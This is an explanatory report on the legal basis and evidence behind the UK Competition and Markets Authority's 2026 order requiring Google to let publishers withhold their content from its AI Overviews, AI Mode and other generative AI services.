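# The legal basis of the UK order letting publishers opt out of Google's AI search features

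## Why publishers could not keep their content out of Google's AI answers

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers keep the content it collects for its search engine out of its generative AI. Google must also explain how its AI uses that content, give publishers figures on how users respond to it, and attribute it clearly in AI-generated search results. The CMA called the opt-out a world first.

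The order is legally a conduct requirement, a binding rule on how a firm must behave. The CMA could impose it because it had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the Act). The text of the order, the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, which includes retailers and hobbyist bloggers as well as newspapers.

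Publishers complained mainly about two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates in reply to a query and usually places above the list of links. AI Mode is a conversational version of Search in which the AI response fills the results page. Before the order, a publisher could keep a page out of these features only by giving up some or all of its visibility in ordinary search.

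### From web page to AI answer

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, is a program that visits web pages, copies them and follows their links to other pages. Google analyses the copies and stores the results in an index. When someone types a query, Google searches this index, not the live web. It ranks the matching pages and shows a list of links, most with a short extract called a snippet. Publishers let Googlebot crawl their sites because links in the search results bring them readers.

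Google also uses the copies for AI. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which proposed the order, lists three uses: AI features in Search, AI products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI (a service that lets developers use Google's models), and the development of the models behind all of them. A page can enter these systems through training, fine-tuning or grounding. Suppose Googlebot has copied a gardening magazine's article on clearing weeds from a lawn without chemicals.

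Google trains a model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. If the text includes the magazine's article, the article changes the parameters very slightly. The finished model does not look the article up. It may produce advice that the article contained, but with no link and no record of where the advice came from.

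Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task. Google derives the models behind AI Overviews from its general Gemini models, and it could use the article again at this stage, for example to train a model to write summaries. Google told the CMA that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what information to display, and so does not create a substitute for a publisher's website. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* nevertheless treat fine-tuning as a form of training.

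Grounding happens when a user enters a query. Google's guidance for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates several related queries, such as "remove weeds without chemicals", which Google calls query fan-out. Google's ranking systems then retrieve matching pages from the index, and the magazine's article may be one of them. The model receives material from those pages along with the question and writes an answer with links to pages that support it. Engineers also call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

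Grounding uses the current index, so when a publisher wants to withdraw an article, Google can stop retrieving it. But training changes the model's parameters, and Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to the models behind its AI search features. Grounding is also most directly tied to publishers' loss of readers, because responses in AI Overviews and AI Mode closely follow the pages Google has just retrieved.

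### What publishers could do before the order

Google offered four main controls, none of which separated AI answers from ordinary results.

| Control | Where the publisher set it | Effect in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Effect in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on Googlebot | robots.txt, a text file at the root of the site | Google cannot read the page to ground an answer in it | Google cannot read the page to list it normally |
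| noindex | A tag in the page's code | The page disappears | The page disappears |
| nosnippet | A tag in the page's code | Google does not use the page's text as direct input | The link stays but loses its extract |
| Google-Extended | robots.txt | None | None |

Blocking Googlebot or using noindex meant losing readers from Google Search, and few publishers could do without them. The CMA found that Google Search and Google's Discover feed together supplied 37% of online referrals to 13 news and press publishers, more than all other third-party sources combined. One publisher projected internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions.

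Google defended the lack of a separate opt-out by saying that AI could not be separated from Search. *AI features and your website*, Google's guidance before the new controls, described AI as "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". It therefore directed site owners who wanted to manage crawling to the robots.txt rules that governed Search as a whole. Pages could appear in the AI features only if they were eligible for a snippet.

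That condition made nosnippet the closest available control to an opt-out. PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025) reports that from March 2025 Google's documentation applied the tag to web search, Google Images, Discover, AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher therefore could not use it to keep its content out of AI summaries without also losing the extract under its search link. Two finer controls, data-nosnippet (which hides a marked passage) and max-snippet (which caps the length of the extract), also affect the ordinary listing.

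The CMA's main evidence on how much traffic publishers lost in that trade is Google's own research, which found that showing less detail about a publisher's page cut traffic to it by 45%. But Google published the figure in a February 2019 blog post against the EU's copyright directive, when a large loss suited its argument, and the display it tested only broadly matched the effect of nosnippet. The research also predates generative AI in Search. Still, it is hard to doubt that showing less detail reduces traffic, since a reader who sees only a headline has less reason to click. A publisher that used nosnippet lost that detail on every search that listed the page, whereas AI Overviews appeared on only a minority of UK searches in June 2025. Nosnippet also did not remove the overview itself, which Google could still write from other sites' pages.

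Google said that it did not use the Google-Extended control as a ranking signal in Search. But the control covered only the training of future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, and grounding in those services. It did not stop Google from using publishers' content to ground AI Overviews or AI Mode, or for any fine-tuning of the models inside Search. Several publishers also told the CMA that they could not tell which services the control covered.

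The gardening magazine could therefore have opted out through Google-Extended and still found its article summarised at the top of the results page. Adding nosnippet would have removed the article from the summary, but only after Google crawled the page again, which Google said could take several days to several months. The magazine would also have had to guess whether it gained or lost more by adding nosnippet, because Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, counted clicks from AI features together with all other search clicks.

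### How many clicks publishers lost

The best public evidence is a randomised experiment. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States in January 2026 and recorded their searches through a browser extension for up to two weeks each. The extension deleted every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen users, moving the other results up to fill the gap, while another 396 saw Google's normal page. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, but so many dropped out or evaded the redirection that Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

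The April 2026 draft put the fall in clicks at 38%. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* gives the figures from the June revision, which are based on 68,089 searches. When a search triggered an overview, users who saw it clicked on 0.37 outside links per search, compared with 0.62 for users whose extension hid it. Of these searches, 73% ended without a visit to an outside site when the overview was shown, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as one would expect if the extension had changed nothing else.

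The 39.8% loss applies only to searches with an overview, about 41% of the sample. Across all searches, users who saw Google's normal page made 0.53 outside clicks per search. Hiding the overviews would have added roughly 0.10, so the overall loss was about 16%. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. But Google chose the position, not the experimenters, so the kind of question asked may explain part of that pattern. The study excluded phones and British users, so its percentages may not apply exactly to the UK.

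*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the loss of search traffic to one publisher, Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the EU only in early 2025. The study therefore compared monthly visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with those to the same articles in German (499,927 pairs) and French (530,873 pairs), from December 2023 to December 2024. After May 2024, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. The study estimated the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

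Their estimate is much smaller than the experimental one, partly because it averages over many searches that AI Overviews never reached. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and the data do not show which searches displayed an overview. Anything else that drew English-language readers away from Wikipedia in those months would also look like an effect of AI Overviews. These figures come from a revision dated 27 October 2026, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (May 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 15%.

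Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that the discussion site Reddit had more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. The study measured activity on the site, not visits from search. Reddit is also unusual because AI Overviews cite it very often and it has a data-sharing agreement with Google.

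The evidence is weaker for commercial publishers as a group. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association, in which premium publishers' referrals from Google Search fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as reported a rise. A year-on-year comparison cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of other changes over the year.

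Google rejects the claim that its AI features reduce traffic to websites. Google (2025) told site owners that people were using Search more often because of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that overviews showed a wider range of sources. It has also said that clicks from pages with overviews are higher quality, meaning that visitors tend to stay longer. When the Pew Research Center reported in July 2025 that users clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

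In the experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how often people searched, how long they stayed on the sites they visited or how quickly they left. These results count against Google's claims about quality and growing use, but the evidence on use is weaker because two weeks is a short time in which to detect a change in search habits. Links inside the overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks, too few to make up for the clicks lost from the results below them.

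According to the CMA, Google's own randomised trial showed that clicks to publishers' sites fell when an AI Overview appeared, compared with the same kind of search without one. The CMA removed the percentage from the published document. The trial therefore supports critics' claim that clicks fall on those searches, and the public argument is about how far they fall and whether extra searching makes up for it.

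### Timeline

- **January 2025:** The CMA opens an investigation into whether Google should have strategic market status in search.
- **24 June 2025:** The CMA publishes a roadmap of possible measures, a step recorded in the law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*.
- **10 October 2025:** The CMA designates Google in general search.
- **28 January 2026:** The CMA publishes the draft order for consultation.
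- **18 March 2026:** Google announces that it is developing a way for publishers to opt out of generative AI features in Search, as the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the final decision, notes.
- **19 May 2026:** Google announces further AI features for Search, including AI agents.
- **3 June 2026:** The CMA imposes the order.
- **3 December 2026:** Most of the order comes into force.
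- **3 March 2027:** The duty to offer a page-by-page control comes into force.
- **10 October 2030:** The order expires with Google's designation, unless the CMA revokes it sooner or applies it to a new designation.

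## How Google came to be subject to special rules

Before the CMA can impose a conduct requirement on a firm, it must designate the firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, it can do so only after an investigation and a public consultation, and only if four conditions hold:

- The firm carries out a digital activity that is linked to the UK.
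- It has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity.
- It has a position of strategic significance in that activity.
- Its turnover, or that of its corporate group, exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

The CMA opened its investigation of Google on 14 January 2025. It took evidence from more than 80 market participants, obtained about 500 of Google's internal documents and published a proposed decision in June. The Act gave it nine months, until 13 October, to decide. Missing that deadline would have legally counted as a decision not to designate Google. The CMA designated Google on 10 October and gave its reasons in *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025).

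### Turnover, UK link and strategic significance

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of $350 billion (£273.8 billion) for 2024, about eleven times the worldwide threshold. Google's UK revenue, which the CMA puts at £10–20 billion, would have been enough by itself.

An activity is linked to the UK if it has a significant number of UK users, if the firm carries on business in the UK in relation to it, or if it is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. The CMA found that all three conditions were met. Google Search had 60–70 million logged-in mobile users in the UK in December 2024, in a country of about 68 million people, although one person can count as several logged-in users. As evidence of the effect on trade, the CMA cited Google's statement that Search and Google Ads had helped British businesses export more than £20 billion of goods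 and services a year.

A firm has strategic significance under the Act if it meets at least one of four tests: it has significant size or scale in the activity, a significant number of other firms use the activity in their business, its position lets it extend its market power into a range of other activities, or its position lets it strongly influence how other firms behave.

The CMA relied on Google's scale and on the number of firms that use its search services, and did not examine the other two tests in detail. In 2024 the average person in the UK made 5–10 Google searches a day. More than 200,000 businesses and other organisations advertised through Google's search results that year. Google earned £10–20 billion from search advertising in the UK, while Microsoft's Bing, its largest rival among search engines, earned £500–600 million. The cost of Google's search advertising came to nearly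 £400 per UK household.

### What counts as general search

A designation covers a particular activity rather than a whole company, so the CMA had to describe what Google does in search and decide which products that activity includes. It described general search as a service that searches the web, and can also draw on other sources, "to return information on any subject". The words "any subject" separate Google Search from specialised services such as Skyscanner, which searches for flights. The CMA added the reference to other sources after Google pointed out that Search also uses licensed data, feeds from websites and user reviews.

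Google accepted most of this description but wanted to limit it to services whose "primary purpose" is to search the web. It argued that the limit would clarify which products future rules could affect. The CMA refused because it had already stated the purpose of the activity in its description and listed the products in its decision. Google's wording would probably have made it harder to later include a product with many uses, such as the Gemini assistant.

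The CMA treated general search and the search advertising that pays for it as a single activity, called general search services. Google supported this grouping. The grouping makes little difference, because the CMA also considered that Google met the market power and strategic significance conditions in each activity separately.

| Google product | Within the designation? | The CMA's reason |
|---|---|---|
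| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes | They are part of what Google Search returns to users |
| Top Stories, the News tab and Discover | Yes | They show results from Google's general search systems |
| Google News, the separate news product | No | It returns only pages from news sources |
| Programmable Search Engine, a search box for other firms' websites | Only when set to search the whole web | A box limited to chosen sites does not provide general search |
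| Gemini assistant | No | It uses search results as one input among many, and few people used it for search |
| Vertex AI | No | Developers can use Google Search through it, but it does not itself provide general search |

No respondent to either CMA consultation argued for leaving AI Overviews or AI Mode out of the designation. Google told the CMA that AI Overviews are "not a separable service", because Search generates them in reply to the same queries and for the same purpose as its other results. That position, which Google had also taken in its guidance to website owners, made it hard for the company to argue that its AI features fell outside a designation for search.

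Gemini was harder to classify because it can ground its answers in Google Search results, though Google said it did so for only a minority of prompts. The CMA concluded that in these cases Gemini was a user of Google's general search, so the designation covered the results that Search supplied but not the assistant itself.

Gemini differs little from AI Overviews technically, since Google grounds both in search results. The CMA relied more on how Google offered each product and how people used it. AI Overviews appear on the search results page, whereas Gemini had its own app, brand and paid subscriptions. In a survey for the CMA, between 5% and 9% of consumers said they used AI assistants often or most often for simple searches, such as finding a particular website or a product to buy. The figure rose to 17% for less simple information. Prompts to Gemini from non-business users amounted to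 less than 1% of the number of Google searches.

Several publishers, including DMG Media and Guardian Media Group, wanted Gemini included. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, warned that Google could easily change several of the factors behind the exclusion. The warning is fair, because Google decides how to brand Gemini, how to charge for it and how closely to connect it to Search.

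The CMA promised to consult publicly before adding Gemini's search uses to the designation. Google wanted it to reopen the question only if the key facts changed, for example if Google branded, offered and sold Gemini together with Search and Gemini became the leading AI assistant. The CMA declined to commit to such conditions. It also rejected Google's argument that no conduct requirement could affect Gemini while the assistant was outside the designation, because the Act allows some rules to apply beyond the designated activity.

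### Whether Google's market power is substantial and entrenched

A firm has market power when its customers have few good alternatives or find it hard to switch, so it can raise prices or let quality fall without losing much business. The CMA treats that power as substantial if the firm faces no strong competition in the activity. To decide whether the power is also entrenched, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what would probably happen without a designation.

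Google had received more than 90% of UK queries to conventional search engines for at least 15 years. The CMA put Bing's share below 5% and found that no other search engine had grown significantly relative to Google in that time. Google pointed to indirect competition from other sources of information, such as social media. But TikTok told the CMA that it was not a "meaningful competitive constraint" on Google Search, and specialised sites such as Amazon can answer only some kinds of query.

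AI assistants make Google's share harder to measure. If every prompt to an assistant counts as a query, Google's share had fallen to between 70% and 80% by June 2025. ChatGPT alone received 10–15% as many queries as Google Search that month, up from less than 5% in December 2024. Many of those prompts had nothing to do with search, since people also use assistants to write text and computer code. The CMA therefore preferred to count only prompts that an assistant answered using a search system, and by that measure Google still had more than 90%.

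The CMA's preferred count probably overstates Google's position. Someone who asks ChatGPT a factual question may get an answer from the model's training alone, and that answer can replace a Google search just as well. The wider count probably understates Google's position, so the true figure is probably between the two. Google has a very large lead even on the lower figure.

The CMA did not rely on shares alone. It cited a 2020 Google study, which had come out in a US court case, showing that Google would not lose significant search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. It also calculated that Google's UK search business earned at least £3–4 billion more in 2024 than investors would need as a normal return. Competition would usually reduce profits of that size, but several barriers protect them:

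- Google pays Apple to make it the default search engine on Apple devices.
- It controls Android and Chrome, through which many people reach a search engine.
- It sees far more queries and clicks than its rivals, and uses them to improve its results.
- A rival would need to build and maintain a very large index of the web, or buy results from Google or Microsoft.

The forecast was more open to dispute. Google said that the CMA had given too little weight to the rapid growth of AI assistants and the money invested in them. The CMA replied that assistants were an emerging threat, but that no one could yet tell how people would use them or how the assistants would make money from search. Assistants also faced many of the same barriers as other search engines. Google, by contrast, could add AI to a product people already used. The number of UK searches showing AI Overviews exceeded the number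 of queries ChatGPT received for any purpose. Seven of the 11 investor reports the CMA reviewed suggested that Google was well placed to respond.

Google also argued that the CMA had reversed the burden of proof. Under the CMA's guidance, substantial market power today generally supports a finding that the power is entrenched, unless there is "clear and convincing evidence" that it will probably disappear. The CMA answered that it had decided on the balance of probabilities, with no presumption either way. Google's objection has some force, because uncertainty about AI tends to favour designation under the guidance. But the CMA also had positive evidence that Google's power would last, above all that its market share had barely changed in 15 years. A US federal court had reached a similar view in September 2025, finding that generative AI products were "not yet close to replacing" conventional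 search engines.

### Designation without a finding of wrongdoing

Designation concerns a firm's power and position rather than its behaviour, so the CMA did not need to find that Google had broken any law, and it made no such finding. Designation also did not oblige Google to change how it treated publishers, because the Act contains no rules of conduct that apply automatically to a designated firm. The CMA had to consult again and justify each rule separately. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, a firm that the European Commission designates as a "gatekeeper" automatically becomes subject to a range of obligations.

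Ordinary UK competition law, in Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, forbids firms from abusing a dominant position. To use it against Google, the CMA would normally have to define a market, show that Google dominated it and prove that particular conduct was an abuse before it could order Google to stop. In the publishers' case, it would have had to prove that Google acted unlawfully by using their pages in AI answers without a separate opt-out. Under the 2024 Act, it could consider what rule would be justified for the future without deciding whether Google had acted unlawfully.

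Parliament created the new system partly because the old one was slow. In 2019 a government panel led by the economist Jason Furman recommended an approach that would be "more flexible, predictable and timely". The American case against Google shows how slow the traditional route can be. A federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, but did not give its opinion on remedies until September 2025.

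Google argued that "substantial" market power must mean at least as much power as "dominance" does under the 1998 Act. The CMA disagreed, since the 2024 Act does not mention dominance or require the CMA to define a market. It pointed out that Parliament had expressly adopted the dominance test in the Communications Act 2003 and could have done so again. The disagreement could matter for a firm with a weaker position, but it probably makes little difference for Google, whose share of more than 90% of queries over 15 years would also be strong evidence of dominance.

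### How long the designation lasts

The designation took effect on 11 October 2025, according to the CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* (2025), and runs for five years. Under the Act, the CMA can reopen it at any time and revoke it if Google no longer meets the conditions. The CMA must also begin a new investigation at least nine months before the five years end, to decide whether to designate Google again.

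The CMA can also revise its description of the activity without restarting the five years, as long as the activity remains substantially the same. It could use this power to add Gemini's search uses. It would need a separate investigation to designate Google for AI assistants in general. Google already has a second designation, for its mobile platform, made on 22 October 2025 (CMA, *Google's mobile platform*).

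As of 21 March 2026, the CMA's case page for the search investigation, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, listed no court challenge to the designation and no change to its scope.

In September 2026 the CMA proposed that Google include AI assistants among the options when Android and Chrome users choose a search service. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome search choice* reports that the CMA cited "rapid developments" in how people look for information, including the use of ChatGPT and Perplexity instead of search engines. These developments are directly relevant to the CMA's five-year forecast, but the proposal would not change which Google products the designation covers. On 26 October 2026 the CMA published the responses to its consultation on the proposal.

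## The power to impose the order and the limits on it

Designation allowed the CMA to make rules for Google, but sections 19 to 21 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* limit what kinds of rules it can make and for what purposes. Much of the order fits easily within those limits. The CMA had more to explain where it treated the use of publishers' pages in AI as a form of product tying, and where it applied a rule about search to Gemini and Vertex AI.

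### What every conduct requirement must satisfy

Section 19(1) lets the CMA impose a conduct requirement by giving the designated firm a notice. Under section 19(3), the requirement must concern how the firm conducts itself "in relation to a relevant digital activity", which for this order means general search services. The CMA must also consider the requirement proportionate for the purposes of at least one of three objectives:

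- Fair dealing: users and potential users of the activity receive fair treatment and can deal with the firm on reasonable terms.
- Open choices: they can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other firms.
- Trust and transparency: they have the information they need to understand the firm's services, including the terms, and to make properly informed decisions about whether and how to deal with the firm.

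All three objectives protect users, but publishers look more like suppliers because they provide the pages that Search displays. The CMA pointed in its consultation document to section 118 of the Act, under which using a service includes interacting with it "in any way, directly or indirectly". A magazine that lets Googlebot copy its pages and receives readers through Google's links interacts with Search in this sense.

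The CMA relied on fair dealing and on trust and transparency, but not on open choices. It expects the order to help Google's competitors by giving them more equal access to publishers' content, but it counted this as a benefit of the order, not as its legal purpose. That was probably safer, because an opt-out for publishers does not directly help anyone switch from Google to another search engine.

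Under section 19(5), whether a requirement is proportionate depends on what it is "intended to achieve", so the CMA had to define its aim before weighing costs and benefits. The CMA wants publishers to have enough control, information and trust in Google's attribution to make informed and meaningful decisions about how they deal with Google Search. This broad aim can justify more duties than a narrow one such as restoring lost clicks.

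Section 19(10) imposes a lighter duty concerning consumers, requiring the CMA to "have regard in particular to" the benefits to them that it considers likely, whether direct or indirect. The CMA expects that supporting publishers will improve the quality and availability of web content, that attribution will help people judge what they read, and that fairer competition will produce better AI services.

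In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google argued for a stricter standard while objecting to a separate draft requirement on fair ranking. It wrote that the CMA had to establish "conclusively" that its requirements were proportionate and likely to benefit consumers, citing tribunal rulings from 2009 and 2012 about the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors. Section 19 does not support so high a standard, since it refers to what the CMA "considers" and to likely benefits. The CMA still needs evidence and sound reasons for its judgement.

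Section 21 requires the notice to state the requirement and the activity it concerns, the CMA's reasons, the objective, the expected benefits, the permitted type of requirement, the starting date, the last day of the designation period and any interaction with other conduct requirements. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers most of these directly but refers readers to the final decision for the reasons and benefits. A strict reader of section 21 could object that the notice itself must include them, but the objection would be technical, because the CMA published the full reasons on the same day.

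### How the CMA matched the order to the closed list

A conduct requirement must also belong to one of the 13 types permitted by section 20, in *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Act. Five types require a firm to do something: trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively, give users clear information, explain important changes in advance, and present options so users can choose in their own interests.

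The other eight let the CMA stop a firm from discriminating between users, favouring its own products, using other activities to strengthen its power in the designated one, or tying its products together. The CMA can also stop the firm from restricting interoperability, how people use the designated activity, or their use of other firms' products, and from using data unfairly.

The CMA cannot add to this list. The Secretary of State can amend it by regulations, which Parliament must approve. The CMA used three of the 13 types:

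| Permitted type | Paragraphs of the order | What those paragraphs require of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Section 20(3)(d): preventing a firm from requiring or incentivising users of one product to use its other products | 3–5 and 9 | Provide controls over training and grounding, keep them up to date, respect publishers' choices and not penalise publishers for using the controls |
| Section 20(2)(c): obliging a firm to give users clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information about the designated activity | 6–8 | Explain how its AI uses publishers' content and what the controls do, provide engagement figures, attribute content and explain its approach to attribution and factual accuracy |
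| Section 20(2)(e): obliging a firm to present options and default settings so that users can make informed and effective decisions | 6 | Explain how its AI uses publishers' content and what the controls do |

The CMA named both the fair dealing objective and the trust and transparency objective for the order as a whole, without assigning one to each paragraph. Paragraphs 1 and 2 define terms and set the order's scope, so they do not need to fall within a permitted type themselves.

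Paragraph 8.a requires Google to attribute content clearly in AI answers and give readers a way to reach it. This duty fits the CMA's classification less neatly than the other duties do. In its notice, the CMA classified it as information for publishers, but the people who see the attribution are searchers. The duty still fits the Act, because section 20(2)(c) covers information for any users of the designated activity.

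### The page-level opt-out, traced back to the Act

Suppose that a gardening magazine wants to keep its article on lawn weeds out of AI Overviews but is happy for Google to summarise its other pages. It also wants the article to keep its normal place and extract in ordinary search. The legal basis for that choice runs from the order to the Act as follows:

1. Paragraph 3.b of the order obliges Google to give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from AI features in Search. Paragraph 4.b adds that the controls must let the magazine withhold a single page from grounding, "effectively and efficiently".
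2. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a rule about grounding them clearly concerns Google's conduct in relation to general search, as section 19(3) requires.
3. The CMA places the control under section 20(3)(d). Without it, the magazine would have to accept the use of its article in AI answers as a condition of a normal listing, or withdraw a larger part of its site.
4. The magazine counts as a user of Search, so the CMA can pursue fair treatment and reasonable terms for it under section 19(6), the fair dealing objective. Knowing what the control does also helps the magazine to make an informed decision, as section 19(8) envisages.
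5. The CMA concluded that a control for whole sites would not bring the same benefits, because some sites mix pages that the publisher can afford to withdraw with pages that it cannot. It treated this as part of its case for proportionality under section 19(5).
6. Section 19(11) lets the CMA decide when a requirement takes effect. Google said that a page-level control needed nine months, and the CMA set 3 March 2027 for this paragraph.

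Since 3 December 2026, the order has required Google to offer a control for a directory, meaning a folder of pages within a site. Until March, Google does not have to offer the magazine a way to withhold just one article.

The step from the control to section 20(3)(d) bears the most weight, and all of paragraphs 3 to 5 and 9 depend on it.

### Whether an AI opt-out is a rule against tying

Tying means making customers who want one product take another with it. Section 20(3)(d) lets the CMA stop a firm from "requiring or incentivising" users of one of its products to use its other products alongside a service within the designated activity. For example, an app store owner might make developers who sell through the store use its payment service.

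In the CMA's view, Google put publishers in a similar position. Publishers wanted to appear in ordinary search results, and Google's terms for this included the use of their pages in AI. The comparison is persuasive in substance, but the wording of the provision raises several problems.

A magazine probably "uses" AI Overviews, as section 118 defines the word, when Google summarises its article. The CMA cited the same definition to show that publishers use Search. The magazine supplies material to AI Overviews and may receive clicks from the links there, so it interacts with the feature indirectly even if nobody at the magazine ever opens it. In ordinary English, we would say that Google uses the magazine's work, but Parliament chose a very wide definition.

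It is also debatable whether AI Overviews are one of Google's "other products". Google says they cannot be separated from Search, and the CMA included them in the designation. If they are part of Search, a publisher whose content appears in them is not using a second product.

The CMA answered this point in a footnote to its consultation document, citing paragraph 191 of the government's Explanatory Notes. According to that paragraph, section 20(3)(d) also covers a firm that makes people use one part of a designated activity alongside another. Ordinary results and AI Overviews can be two parts of general search, just as an app store and its payment service can be two parts of one activity.

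Two government departments prepared the Explanatory Notes to help people understand the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The notes are not part of the Act, and Parliament did not endorse them. Courts can consult such notes for context, but the words of the Act prevail.

The wording of section 20(3)(d) gives the CMA some support. It refers to services "comprised in" the designated activity, which allows for an activity made up of several services. It also distinguishes one of the firm's products from its other products without requiring the others to fall outside the designated activity.

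The words "requiring or incentivising" are easier to apply. Publishers that used the old controls to opt out of AI Overviews lost visibility, which gave them at least an incentive to stay in, even though Google did not formally require them to take part.

It matters little that the order makes Google build an opt-out, because section 20(3) covers requirements "for the purpose of preventing" certain conduct. A working opt-out serves that purpose better than a ban on tying would by itself, because publishers cannot refuse the AI features without a way to do so.

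The CMA's final decision records no objection from Google to the use of section 20(3)(d). Google supported the aim of giving publishers control and said a new control over grounding in Search was achievable. It opposed a control over training and fine-tuning inside Search, which the CMA later added, on the grounds that it would harm innovation and ranking.

Google's explicit objections about legal basis were to two other measures, neither of which the CMA imposed. Google wrote that the CMA had "no legal basis" for demanding separate figures for each search feature, and that splitting Google-Extended into one control for training and another for grounding lacked "any legal or evidential basis".

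Independent commentators have supported the CMA's account of the problem. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age (SCiDA), an academic project, described "a fundamental asymmetry" between Google and publishers arising from AI responses in search. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) argued that Google had used its market position to limit publishers' choices about how their content appears in Google's answers. KGI's argument comes close to the idea behind section 20(3)(d), since a firm that doesn't let publishers appear in ordinary search alone is in effect requiring them to accept AI answers too. But a court would also have to accept that supplying content counts as using a product.

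The CMA did not rely on another item on the list, preventing a firm from "using data unfairly", although it may seem to describe the publishers' complaint more naturally. That item would have raised its own questions, such as whether a published article counts as data and what makes a use unfair. The CMA also did not rely on the type that requires fair and reasonable terms, which matters mainly for payment.

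The choice matters if anyone challenges the order, because the notice names no other permitted type for the controls or for the ban on penalising publishers. If a court rejected the CMA's reading of section 20(3)(d), the CMA would probably have to consult again and impose those duties on a different basis. On balance, the CMA's reading seems sound for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because the wide definition of "using" and the reference to services comprised in an activity both support it.

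### How a rule about search reaches Gemini and Vertex AI

The designation excludes Gemini and Vertex AI, but paragraph 3.a requires Google to let publishers withhold content from both. The order calls such products "broader generative AI services" and calls AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features "search generative AI features".

The order is connected to search through the content it covers. It applies to "Search Content", meaning publishers' content that Google collects through Googlebot or any other crawler that crawls the open web for general search. It regulates what Google may do with pages that publishers made available for search, but not Gemini's price, its appearance or which questions it answers.

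The CMA reasoned that publishers cannot realistically block Googlebot, so they can make a meaningful decision about Search only if they can also refuse the use of their pages in other products. It was also concerned that Google could otherwise benefit from its position in search when competing with other AI firms.

The Act permits this argument. Section 19(3) requires only that the conduct be "in relation to" the designated activity, and deciding how to use content collected for search can reasonably count as such conduct. Section 20(3)(d) refers to a firm's "other products" without limiting them to the designated activity. The provision would be of little use against tying if it could not cover products outside that activity.

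Google could reasonably object that the CMA has used the rule against tying to avoid a condition that Parliament set for rules about a firm's activities outside the designated one. Section 20(3)(c) deals expressly with those activities. It lets the CMA restrict them only if they are likely to materially increase the firm's market power, or materially strengthen its strategic position, in the designated activity. The CMA did not rely on that provision for Gemini.

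The likely reply is that each permitted type of requirement applies independently of the others. Section 20(3)(d) is limited to cases where the firm pushes users to take the other product alongside a service in the designated activity. Paragraph 3.a stays within that limit because it covers only content that Google collected for search.

The CMA has a weaker factual case on the use of Search Content outside Search than on its use inside Search. Google-Extended already covered both products, and Google argued that it had therefore solved any problem outside Search. Publishers were unsure what Google-Extended covered, which is a reason to explain it better but does not show that Google required anyone to supply content to Gemini.

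The CMA did not need to show that, because section 20(3) allows rules that prevent conduct and does not require the firm to have engaged in it already. Before the order, Google could have narrowed or withdrawn Google-Extended at any time, but paragraph 3.a now legally requires it to provide an effective control.

The information requirement has a weaker link to the relevant digital activity. Paragraph 6 requires Google to explain how it uses Search Content to train and ground all its generative AI, including Gemini. But section 20(2)(c) covers information "about the relevant digital activity", and section 20(2)(e) covers options and settings in relation to that activity. On a narrow reading, an explanation of how Google trains Gemini is information about Gemini rather than search.

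Google objected to the draft of this duty, which it read as a broad obligation to disclose how its AI works "beyond Search". The CMA says the required information is about search because it concerns the use of content that Google collected for search. That is defensible if the terms on which a publisher appears in Search include how its pages are later used, since the trust and transparency objective expressly includes terms. In the final order, the CMA narrowed the duty to information that helps publishers decide whether to use the controls, which is closer to Google's suggestion that transparency should follow the controls.

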